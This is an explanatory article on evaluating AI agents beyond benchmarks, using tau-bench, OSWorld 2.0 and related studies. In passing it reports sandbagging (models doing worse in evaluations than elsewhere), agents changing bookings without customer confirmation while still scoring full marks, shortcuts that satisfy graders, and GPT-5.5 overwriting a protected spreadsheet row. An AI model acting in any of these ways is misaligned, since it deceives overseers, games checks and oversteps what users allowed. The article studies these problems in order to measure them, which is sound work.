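# Evaluating AI systems beyond benchmarks: realistic tests, modes of interaction, and what they add

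## What a benchmark measures and what a realistic test changes

Evaluating an AI system means running it and observing what it does in order to support a claim about it, such as that it can repair software or that an airline could leave customer service to it. Most published evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that evaluators run in the same way on every system. Benchmarks are inexpensive to run, and their scores are easy to compare. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends them especially to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective. Other evaluations test the system with real people, on real work or in live computer systems, or in close imitations of these. They are slower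 and produce fewer numbers, but researchers run them because a good benchmark score does not establish what will happen once people start to use the system.

### A change of flight

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's chat service to change her flight. The service uses a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. On its own, the model can only write. To change a booking, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions, memory and tools for searching for flights, cancelling a reservation or charging a card. The model and scaffold together form an agent, which takes a series of actions through tools towards a goal. The transcript is the full record of the agent's messages and actions during a run.

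Not everybody defines an agent this way. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of more than 40 experts and finds no consensus. Some definitions require only tool use, while others also require planning or continual learning. For testing, the wording matters less than the practical consequence that the instructions, settings and tools are part of what the test measures, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) explains. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold, and the same model may do worse with a clumsier flight search tool.

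*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) turns the airline scene into a benchmark. Its small simulated airline has 300 flights between 20 US cities, 500 customers, 2,000 reservations, 13 tools and a written policy. A second language model, called a simulated user, plays the customer and follows an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel the reservation and book a new flight.

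An automatic grader (a program or model that decides without a human whether the agent has done the task) makes two checks. It compares the final database with the one correct final database, and it searches the agent's messages for the facts the customer needed to hear. Each check gives 0 or 1 and the score is their product, so an agent that makes the right booking but leaves out a price the customer asked for gets zero, the same as an agent that does nothing. This is fair only if each task has one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues repeatedly revised each customer's instruction by hand until they found no ambiguity left. After that, grading is fast and the same for every agent.

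The designers acknowledge that under this scoring rule, an agent can break the policy by changing the booking without asking the customer to confirm, and still get full marks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) keeps the rule unchanged for its airline task so that its scores remain comparable with earlier ones. It also has a language model judge whether the agent followed the policy, but that judgement doesn't count toward the score.

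### Four parts, each real or artificial

Every test has a task, an environment the agent works in, usually another party it deals with, and a judge of success. In the airline benchmark, all four are artificial. An evaluator can make any one of them real without changing the others.

An evaluator could make the task more realistic by drawing requests from an airline's archive of customer chats, while keeping the same invented database and simulated user. Some customers in the archive would have lost their booking number or want something the policy doesn't cover. Many of their requests would have no single correct outcome, so the evaluator could no longer grade the system by comparing databases. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Roughly a third used partly real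 ones, such as shopping errands that researchers collected from real people and had the system carry out on a mock website.

Real surroundings would mean connecting the agent to the live reservation system, where seats can sell out mid-conversation, the payment service can hang, and a page can put up a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. These obstacles make the test harder but not necessarily better. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that an agent may fail at a CAPTCHA although it could do the job behind it. They had an agent publish an app in Apple's App Store and let humans help with such obstacles. Live surroundings also take away the benchmark's great advantage of testing every agent under the same conditions, because two agents tested a day apart no longer face the same flights. A wrong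 cancellation would also leave a real passenger without a seat.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment on τ-bench in which people replaced the simulated user while the agent and the scoring rule stayed the same. The people followed scripts, one of which asks the participant to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle and gives rules for playing the role. Someone playing a customer loses nothing if the agent books the wrong day, so even a test with human users can be only partly realistic. In other tests, the agent may deal only with a command line or a screen. The term "interaction mode" covers both who or what the agent deals with and the channel it uses.

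The last element is the judge, which El Filali and Bedar say can be a program, a person or another model. Model judges can grade many open-ended answers but have their own biases, while human experts are the most trustworthy and the slowest. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching with a stored answer, and 13.0% used human ratings. A real judge is someone whose verdict would count in practice, in this case the traveller or her airline's service manager. The manager could read transcripts from the invented airline, with its simulated customers, and mark down every agent that skipped the confirmation, so their scores would fall even though their behaviour was the same.

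If an evaluator changes one part of a test at a time and the result changes, they know why. A test in which all four parts are real comes closest to actual use, but when an agent does badly in it, the cause may be hard to find.

### Validity and reliability

Researchers describe the quality of a test in terms borrowed from psychology and the other social sciences. One of these is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. If the airline score is meant to measure good customer service, its construct validity is weaker because an agent can pass while acting without the customer's consent.

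Internal validity is the degree to which a study's result is due to the claimed cause. If one agent beats another, but only the winner's scaffold retried every failed search, the comparison does not show that the winner's model was better.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. An agent that handles polite simulated customers at a fictional American airline may not handle a stranded family at a real one.

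The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten governmental members. Making a test realistic does not guarantee all three. A live trial at one airline in a quiet week could measure service well that week and still be a poor guide to the Christmas rush. If its judge counted only completed bookings, the trial would not measure service well even for the quiet week.

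Reliability means consistency, and writers on AI apply the word to two things. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies it to scoring, where two judges who read the same transcript should reach the same verdict but often do not. When Bean and colleagues had 46 of their papers reviewed a second time, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so their percentages also depend partly on judgement.

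Others mean the consistency of the agent. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate tries. If an agent has had n tries at a task and succeeded in c of them, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all tasks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Programmers more often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Take an agent that gets a rebooking right in six tries out of eight. For two tries, pass@2 is 27/28, or about 96%, while pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. The higher figure suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep the one that works. An airline gets one try per customer.

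In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single try, but its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding on all eight tries at the same task, was about 25%. Both figures are far out of date as measures of what models can do. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the model would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. It must have been able to do some tasks almost always and others hardly ever, which the 61% average doesn't show.

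### From question sets to the open world

Kapoor and colleagues arrange evaluations of what AI systems can do along a gradient of five levels. They also published the paper as an essay, which names examples for each level. The airline can illustrate all five levels.

- Question-and-answer sets, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The model picks the fare class that allows changes. Grading is trivial, but few customers put their problems as multiple-choice questions.
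- Open-ended chat benchmarks, such as WildBench. The model writes a reply to a customer's complaint, and the exchange ends after one turn or a few.
- Agent benchmarks that look only at the outcome, such as SWE-bench, where agents repair real faults in software and automatic tests check the repair. The airline benchmark belongs here too. The score shows whether the agent did the task and leaves out how.
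- Agent benchmarks with analysis of the transcripts. Somebody now reads how the agent reached the right database, and may discover the missing confirmation or a trick that satisfied the grader. The tasks remain predefined and the surroundings closed off.
- Open-world evaluations: one or a few long real-world tasks, which evaluators judge mainly by reading what the agent did. An agent might spend two weeks arranging travel for an actual conference, with real tickets and real guests.

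There is no sharp line between benchmarks and open-world evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues weigh five features: how open the environment is, how long and complex the task is, how many tasks there are, whether humans may step in, and whether the verdict comes from reading or from an average score. No single feature is decisive, so they count an experiment in which agents wrote a compiler as open-world although it ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of long professional tasks, was designed for expert graders and is close to the open-world end. But the scores people usually quote come from a version in which a language model grades the same tasks, and that version works much more like an outcome-only benchmark.

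The gradient also does not rank tests from worse to better. The paper that proposes it presents open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks, and acknowledges that a handful of runs cannot show which of two agents is stronger, because one agent's results may vary more from run to run than the two agents differ. The gradient orders tests of what an AI system can do, and has no obvious place for studies of what people achieve with the system's help. The International Network lists these "human uplift studies" as a separate kind of evaluation. They compare people who have access to the AI system with people who have only, for example, an internet search.

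Writers use "field testing" to mean different things. Tabassi and colleagues use it broadly, for controlled pilots, monitored trials with real users and even red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. In the report on its ARIA pilot, NIST (2025) uses it for people trying out an application in a realistic setting. Those testers were real people, but they were doing an exercise. The instructions for the travel task begin "Suppose you want to plan some upcoming travel", and another NIST document for ARIA speaks of "pseudo-real world conditions". In a field evaluation in the stricter sense, the intended users use the system, or the system acts on the live systems it is meant for. Readers of a "field test" should therefore check whether the participants were using the system for a real need, such as a trip they had to book.

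The table sorts the main kinds of evidence by which of their parts are usually real. A randomized trial assigns the AI system to people or tasks at random.

| Kind of evidence | Task | Surroundings | Other party | Judge of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | mostly artificial | artificial | none or simulated | mostly a program or model |
| Controlled simulation | artificial | artificial | simulated | program or model |
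| Real people in place of simulated users | artificial | artificial | real, playing a role | program, sometimes also the people |
| Laboratory study of people using AI | set by researchers | artificial | real, recruited | researchers and participants |
| Randomized trial in a workplace or clinic | real | real | real | results of the work |
| Expert review of work that passed an automatic test | often real | artificial | usually none | real |
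| Case report of an agent on a long task | mostly real | often real | sometimes real | people who read the transcript |
| Records of deployment and user surveys | real | real | real | users, or researchers afterwards |

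## The argument from measurement theory for realistic tests, and its critics

Predicting how well an agent will do at work from its benchmark score requires an inference. Proponents of realistic tests argue that the features that make benchmarks convenient also make this inference unreliable, and that a score can either overstate or understate how well the agent will do. Defenders of benchmarks reply that a flawed measure is still valuable if everyone can repeat it, and that scores on very different benchmarks correlate too closely to be meaningless.

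### Why scores can be too high

Kapoor and colleagues argue that anyone who can benchmark a task can also train a model to do it. A benchmark requires a precise specification of each task and a program or model that checks the result. Reinforcement learning requires the same two things, because the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Harbor, a platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for this kind of training.

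This can matter even if developers don't cheat, because they can keep the test tasks out of the training data and still train on very similar ones. A model that has practised on thousands of invented flight bookings will probably do better on the invented bookings in τ-bench. It may also do better at a real airline, but real tasks are often not fully specified, and programs often can't check the results. A customer who writes that her father is ill and she needs to get home has not named a flight, and no database holds a single right answer. If practice helps more with fully specified tasks than with requests like hers, the score will rise faster than the ability people take it to measure.

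Whether practice works that way is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between jobs. A refund of a fixed sum is easy to specify and check, so training for the benchmark is more or less training for the job. Developers can also train on vaguer work by having people or models judge the attempts. The argument gives a reason to expect benchmarks to overstate ability, mainly where goals are unclear, but it doesn't establish by how much.

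Scores can also rise for cruder reasons. Test questions get into the training data, and most developers neither track nor disclose this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-initiated review of research (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Scoring rules can also reward guessing. In a four-option medical exam with no penalty for errors, a blind guess earns a quarter of a mark on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. A developer who trains for the exam may therefore produce a model that always guesses, which is harmful when a doctor relies on it. The choice of questions can also make scores misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that uses easy numbers because students take it without calculators. A good score is therefore weak evidence of ability on problems with large numbers.

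### Why scores can be too low

The opposite error comes from the limits on money and time that keep a benchmark affordable and uniform. An agent that could finish a long job may reach those limits first. When the AI company Anthropic had agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, the experiment cost about $20,000. The App Store test by Kapoor and colleagues cost about $1,000, and at that price a single pass through 300 tasks would cost $300,000. However, the App Store test is a poor example of how much an agent needs to spend to do a hard task, because developing the app cost only about $25, while 97.5% of the money went on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

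CAPTCHAs and limits on how often a program can call a service also lower benchmark scores, because nobody can help a model through hundreds of tasks, and help would spoil the comparison. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require at least some answers in a structured format such as JSON, and a model can make formatting errors even when its answer is correct. In some experiments, models have also done worse in evaluations than elsewhere, a pattern that Bengio and colleagues call "sandbagging".

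However, people use "understate" in two different senses. Kapoor and colleagues mainly want to know the most an agent can do with ample resources, because abilities that now appear only under favourable conditions may soon be common. An airline wants to know how the agent will do on an ordinary day with the budget it is willing to pay for. If that budget is tight and no staff are free to help, a benchmark with the same limits doesn't understate how well the agent will do for the airline.

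### The gap as a difference between two expected scores

A formula forces the evaluator to say which conditions of use they have in mind. Let Y be the result of one run, 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. Let B stand for the conditions of the benchmark and U for the conditions of use, each a mix of tasks, surroundings, other parties and judges in the proportions in which they occur. E_B[Y] is the average success rate under benchmark conditions and E_U[Y] is the average success rate in use. The gap is

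G = E_B[Y] − E_U[Y].

If G is positive, the benchmark overstates what the agent achieves in use, and if G is negative, the benchmark understates it.

To see where the gap comes from, an evaluator can make the four parts of the test real one at a time. Call the benchmark score e0. Call the score e1 once the tasks are real, e2 once the surroundings are real as well, e3 once the other party is real too, and e4 once the judge is also real. Then e4 is the expected score in use, and

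G = (e0 − e1) + (e1 − e2) + (e2 − e3) + (e3 − e4).

Each bracket gives one part's contribution, and the brackets always add up to G because the intermediate scores cancel. Budgets, time limits and access to help count as surroundings. The table applies this breakdown to an airline agent, with invented numbers.

| Parts that are real | Expected score (invented) | Contribution to the gap, in points |
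|---|---|---|
| None (the benchmark) | 70% | |
| Task | 52% | +18 |
| Task and surroundings | 72% | −20 |
| Task, surroundings and customer | 69% | +3 |
| All four | 66% | +3 |

The total gap is only 4 points because larger effects happen to offset each other. Real requests are longer and messier, which lowers the agent's score by 18 points, but the airline's larger budget and a clerk who clears blocked payment pages raise it by 20. An evaluator who saw only the first and last rows would think the benchmark nearly right without seeing that this was luck. If the airline later cut the budget and moved the clerk, the agent could lose most of those 20 points, and the evaluator could not have predicted this from the benchmark score.

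The contributions depend on the order of replacement. If the evaluator makes the surroundings real first, the score rises only from 70% to 74%, because the benchmark's short tasks rarely use up the budget. Real tasks then bring it down to 72%, as before. In this order the real tasks account for 2 points of overstatement instead of 18, and the surroundings for 4 points of understatement instead of 20. Both orders are valid, because real requests are hard for this agent mainly when the budget is small, and that effect depends on both parts. An evaluator could average over all the orders, but four parts have 24 orders and 16 combinations to test. Averaging just these two orders gives +10 for the tasks and −12 for the surroundings, but it hides their combined effect, which is the one finding the airline could act on.

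The split also assumes that evaluators can mix the parts freely, but in use the parts are correlated. For example, a storm can cancel flights, fill the queue with anxious customers and slow the reservation system on the same afternoon. An evaluator who samples real requests and real surroundings separately will miss these combinations, so e4 will differ somewhat from the true score in use.

### What reviewers of benchmarks have found

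Few benchmark designers could fill in even the first and last rows of such a table. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 31.2% included a comparison to a more realistic setting.

The review started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, three covered from 2018 to 2024 and three from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened them down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose and annotated the final 445. Most of the papers (78.2%) define what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, as with "harmlessness". Of the benchmarks, 12.3% took all their tasks from whatever data was at hand, and another 27.0% took some of them that way. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in the rest a reader can't easily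 tell whether one model scored higher by chance. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity.

These figures describe what researchers did and reported. A benchmark can predict performance in real use even if its paper never discusses validity, and a careful definition doesn't guarantee that it will. The review also gives obscure benchmarks the same weight as widely quoted ones, and because it stops at 2024, it leaves out most of the newer agent benchmarks. It shows that designers seldom check the inference from score to ability, but it doesn't show that the inference fails.

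Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, look at failures directly. They collected 28 cases (25 by a second count in the same paper) in which a system did well in evaluation and disappointed in use, and they name three ways this happens:

- Proxy displacement: evaluators treat a number that is easy to compute as if it were the thing that matters. Programming assistants passed functional tests at a high rate while nearly 40% of their solutions contained security weaknesses.
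- Temporal collapse: evaluators take performance on the day, with the AI at hand, for lasting ability. Students finish more exercises with a chatbot but often retain no more.
- Distributional concealment: a good average hides bad results for some people or places. Weaker students, for instance, gained less from an AI tool than the average suggested.

The formula for G has the second and third of these faults as well. It compares averages at one point in time, so a gap of zero could consist of a large overstatement for customers with unusual requests and an understatement for everyone else. Mondal and Bhardwaj would measure something different, which they call utility:

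U = C_after − C_before.

Here C is a list of measures of what a person can do, such as the quality of their decisions or how much they remember, and U (unlike the U above) is the change in each measure after the person has used the AI system. The baseline can be the person's ability before they ever used the system, which shows lasting change, or their unaided ability at the same moment, which shows how much the system helps while they are using it. They prefer to keep the measures separate, because a single weighted total would again hide harm to some people behind benefits to others.

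Mondal and Bhardwaj chose cases of failure and did not count the benchmarks that correctly predicted performance in use, so their cases show what such failures look like but not how common they are. Some of the systems are not generative AI. One, a hospital model for predicting sepsis, missed 67% of sepsis cases after good results in its developer's own validation.

Bengio and colleagues call the same problem the "evaluation gap": pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They give three reasons. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability in their title, benchmark results are a poor guide to behaviour with real users, and no set of tests can anticipate every way a system might fail. In one study they describe, extra training to make models sound warmer also made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing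 conspiracy theories, although their benchmark scores stayed about the same. This is good evidence that those benchmarks missed something important, but weaker evidence for Bengio and colleagues' conclusion that some harms become apparent only in deployment, because someone could now write a benchmark for this fault.

The agreement between these reviews is weaker evidence than it might seem, because some of the same people worked on them. Kapoor was in the safety report's writing group, and his co-author Arvind Narayanan was one of its senior advisers.

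### The defence of benchmarks

An advantage of benchmarks is that others can check the results, whereas nobody can repeat last month's trial at an airline. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, says AI research is comparatively reproducible because researchers can copy code, data and models, and can use standard benchmarks to confirm or refute claims quickly. Nguyen adds that this strength is fragile, since different implementations of the same method often give different results, and conclusions about which method is best often change with the experimental settings.

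A small check in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem by comparing the paper's rankings of models on 14 benchmarks with those from an earlier project, HELM. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. It averaged 0.74 on ten of the benchmarks but only 0.25 on the other four, where the model writes a free answer and a program looks for an exact match. The correlation was probably lower on those four because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the paper's did not. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both projects.

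A score can be perfectly reproducible and still not be valid. For example, everyone who re-runs τ-bench will give full marks to an agent that changes a booking without asking the customer.

The argument from cheap comparison is better than its critics usually allow. A benchmark can be far too generous and still rank agents correctly, as long as it is about equally generous to all of them. If G1 and G2 are the gaps for two agents, then

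difference in use = difference on the benchmark − (G1 − G2).

An agent that leads by 6 points on the benchmark will also lead in use unless its gap exceeds the other agent's by 6 points or more. A buyer who only wants the better of two agents therefore needs the gaps to be similar, even if both are large. An open-world test has too few runs to offer such a comparison. But the gaps may well not be similar. If one developer has trained hard on tasks like those in the benchmark and another has not, the first will tend to have the larger gap, so the benchmark will favour its agent.

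Shared benchmarks also organise research. Kapoor and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho, whose 2017 essay called them the "secret sauce" behind fifty years of practical success in AI. They give groups that never meet a common target, so each can see whose method works and build on it. This is a persuasive account of how a field advances, and it holds even if every score is somewhat inflated, provided that methods which raise the score usually help elsewhere too. But it doesn't show that an airline can use a score to predict how many of its customers an agent will serve well, and developers also train for the target that coordinates researchers.

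A defender of benchmarks could accept all these complaints and conclude that designers should make better ones. Bean and colleagues roughly agree. They recommend, for example, testing separately whether a model can handle the required format, so that a formatting error doesn't count as ignorance. Better design could fix much of what their review criticises. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that repairs can keep up, because many flaws appear only when a stronger model finds an unforeseen shortcut. The designers then have to change the benchmark and rerun all the older models, or lose the comparison over time that made it useful. But Kapoor and colleagues agree that a benchmark only has to be a useful proxy, and that it can still measure cost and reliability when the best models score near the maximum.

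Designers can also preserve comparisons over time by combining benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 41 of them into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on several of them, so two models can be compared even if the benchmarks used for one are now too easy for the other. The index gives a single figure for general capability, and Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may score low on it but still be very capable in its own field. An agent built only for airline bookings could be an example.

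### Whether correlation among benchmarks says anything about use

One piece of evidence for benchmarks is that models that rank high on one tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If a mathematics score predicts a coding score this well, both may reflect a general ability that should also help a model serve airline customers.

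Part of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart. A model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test, so a benchmark that covers many years of models will correlate with other such benchmarks whatever it measures. Epoch AI notes this itself, and adds that some of its correlations are based on as few as five models. A correlation that comes largely from the difference between old and new models is little help to a buyer choosing among this year's models.

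Even without that problem, the pattern has two explanations, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them and the scores rise together. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but results in use would differ, because in a contingent world an agent gets better only at what its developer has worked on, which may not include helping stranded families.

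In the same analysis, Epoch AI looked for the few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the variation between models. One combination captures about half of it, and the benchmarks that matter most to that combination all have positive weights. A second, which captures much less, separates models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. The five models that rank highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic has concentrated on agents that write code. But the second combination is barely distinguishable from chance, so the question remains open. Epoch AI suggests testing it with an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for.

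Benchmarks may also agree because they share a method. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, warn that indicators can agree because they share a bias, so agreement is evidence of validity only if there is a good account of why the indicators measure the intended quality. Desai and colleagues tested for this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. Two tests of the same quality should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more than tests of different qualities do (discriminant validity).

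Among benchmarks of ability, the first condition held and the second mostly failed. The rankings of models on reasoning benchmarks agreed with those on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they agreed with one another. Among safety benchmarks, even the first condition often failed. Two benchmarks meant to measure bias, or two meant to measure refusal of harmful requests, frequently had correlations near or below zero. The defence from correlation therefore applies to benchmarks of ability but not to those of safety.

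The way a benchmark was scored predicted its agreement with other benchmarks better than its subject did. The effect of subject disappeared when Desai and colleagues divided the benchmarks into just two groups, those graded by a language model and all the rest. Their clearest example is BBQ, which might ask whether a man or a woman is strong when the text only mentions that both go to the gym. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because of prejudice or poor reasoning, and BBQ's accuracy score follows reasoning benchmarks more closely than other tests of bias. Yet BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new models.

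All 56 benchmarks use single questions or requests and automatic graders, so this study can't show how any of them relates to actual use either. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) goes a little further by comparing scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with rankings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. It finds that models that do better on one don't necessarily do better on the other. Votes on chat answers come from people, though they are still quite different from an airline's results.

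Some algebra shows how much correlation among benchmarks can establish. Let r12 be the correlation between two benchmarks, and let r1 and r2 be the correlations of each with results in use, all for the same set of models. Then r2 must lie between

r1·r12 − √((1 − r1²)(1 − r12²)) and r1·r12 + √((1 − r1²)(1 − r12²)).

Epoch AI's median for r12 is 0.73. At that value, if the first benchmark has no correlation with use, r2 can be anywhere from about −0.68 to 0.68, including zero, so two benchmarks can agree this well while neither predicts use. But if a field study found that the first benchmark correlates with use at 0.9, r2 would have to be at least 0.36, even if nobody had tested the second benchmark in the field. Evidence that one benchmark predicts use can thus support the same conclusion about benchmarks that agree with it, but the first such evidence has to come from studies that compare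 benchmark ranks with results in use.

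## Controlled simulation: with whom and through what an agent interacts

Simulations can't supply that evidence, because nobody in them uses the agent for a real purpose. But nearly everything in them is artificial, so an evaluator can change one condition at a time and see how the score changes. One such condition is the interaction mode. A request for a different flight can reach an agent as a line of data, a web page, a typed conversation or a phone call, and an agent that handles one may fail at another.

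| Interaction mode | What can change without the agent | Failure that a simpler mode hides |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with commands or programming interfaces | nothing | (the simplest mode) |
| Screen, mouse and keyboard | the picture, between a look and a click | clicking where a button used to be |
| Simulated user who talks | what the user reveals, and when | acting before asking |
| Simulated user who also acts | the user's own device | knowing the remedy but not getting the user to apply it |
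| Simulated colleagues and events | the task itself | working from outdated instructions |
| Other agents in a market or team | the other side's plans | accepting a bad offer, or doing a job twice |
| Speech in real time | sound and timing | mishearing a name, or talking over the caller |

### Commands and screens

In the simplest mode, the agent gets the whole request at the start, then sends commands and reads text replies. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, is an example. A program can inspect the result, and if the agent fails, it has planned badly or chosen a wrong command, so this mode is a useful baseline for the others.

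*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, gives the agent a desktop computer instead. It has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The designers built copies of 31 web services, so every agent starts with the same inbox and bank account, and no website blocks it. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot and chooses an action, for up to 500 steps. At the end, a program checks the files and records against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. A language model judges what a program can't, such as whether an edited picture looks as requested, and these judgments account for 11.5% of the total score.

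In one task, an advertisement drifts across a travel booking site. The agent finds the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. An agent that sent its booking directly to the reservation system would not have this problem, and a person hardly notices it. Problems like this help explain why tasks that are quick for people are often hard for agents. Of the tasks that a skilled person would finish in under half an hour, 11.1% were easy for the five agents in this analysis and 44.4% were hard, meaning that the agents earned less than 30% of the marks on average.

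An agent given a screen may not use it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the visible interface. The two models bypassed the interface that a user would see in about a third of their 216 runs. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the code inside a spreadsheet file and overwrote a protected row. The difference between their scores therefore partly reflects different ways of working, which makes it weaker evidence of which model is better at using the visible interface.

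*OSWorld 2.0* also contains a cleaner comparison. Two Claude models did the same tasks under the same grader in two modes, taking either one action or several ("batched") between looks at the screen. GPT-5.5 always batches its actions.

| Model and mode | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score | Looks at the screen per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 |
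| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 |

Batching nearly halved the number of looks at the screen, which matters if each look takes time and the page can change in the meantime. The models also completed 2.1 and 4.3 percentage points more of the tasks, but these gains may be due to chance, because a score from 108 tasks has a standard error of almost 4 points.

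### Full completion and partial credit

The table ranks GPT-5.5 and the batched Opus 4.7 differently depending on the column. Opus 4.7 completed more tasks, but GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on websites, defines a partial score for a task with n requirements as

S = (1/n) · (b1 + b2 + … + bn),

where each b is 1 if the agent meets that requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The agent completes the task only if S = 1. Suppose a task has 27 requirements and the agent has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average partial score will be 90%, but it will complete the task only about 6% of the time, because 0.9 to the power of 27 is about 0.06.

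Real requirements aren't independent, and agents tend to do some tasks completely and others badly. Let F be the share of tasks that an agent completes and P its average partial score. Since every completed task has a partial score of 1, the average on the uncompleted tasks is

(P − F) / (1 − F).

This comes to 43% for Opus 4.8 and 38% for Opus 4.7, both batched, and 42% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 finished more tasks than GPT-5.5 but made less progress on the rest. If the finance department rejects any expense claim with an error, full completion is the better measure. An employee who only wants a draft to correct might care more about the partial score, although a lead of 0.6 points is too small to base a choice on.

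Partial scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable either. *WebArena-Pro* counts a requirement as failed if an earlier one that it depends on has failed. *OSWorld 2.0* checks the final state against every checkpoint and doesn't require a fixed order, so the same work could earn a higher score there.

Even two scores on *OSWorld 2.0* may measure different things. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a developer reports that its largest model completed 21.2% of tasks and had a partial score of 53.3%, beating Opus 4.8 on one measure and losing to it on the other. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses an August release of the benchmark and only the 82 tasks that work offline. Before comparing two scores, a reader needs to know the scoring rule, release and set of tasks behind each.

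### A simulated customer, step by step

In τ-bench, the agent has to learn what the customer wants by talking to her. Yao and colleagues built a simulated shop in addition to the airline, and one of the shop's 115 tasks runs as follows.

1. The simulated user plays Mei Davis from a hidden instruction. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is in debt, sad and "very brief".
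2. The agent gets the shop's policy and 15 tools. Under the policy, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Mei can't do both. The tools enforce some rules themselves, for instance by rejecting a payment method that isn't on the customer's account. The agent has to remember the others.
3. Mei makes her request. At each turn the agent either writes to her or calls a tool, up to 30 actions in all. She sees only its messages, and it sees the database only through its tools. It has to find her order, notice the conflict, work out that she would save $54.04 with the return and $41.64 with the exchange, and tell her so.
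4. Mei ends the conversation by sending a stop signal.
5. A program compares the database with the correct one, in which the return of the bottle is the only change, and searches the agent's messages for both amounts.

The database, policy, tools and instruction are the same in every run, while the wording of the conversation varies. If the agent received all of Mei's wishes at the start, it wouldn't have to ask her anything. In another task, a customer wanted to exchange several items. The exchange tool works only once per order, so the policy required the agent to collect the full list first. GPT-4o exchanged one item immediately and then couldn't exchange the rest.

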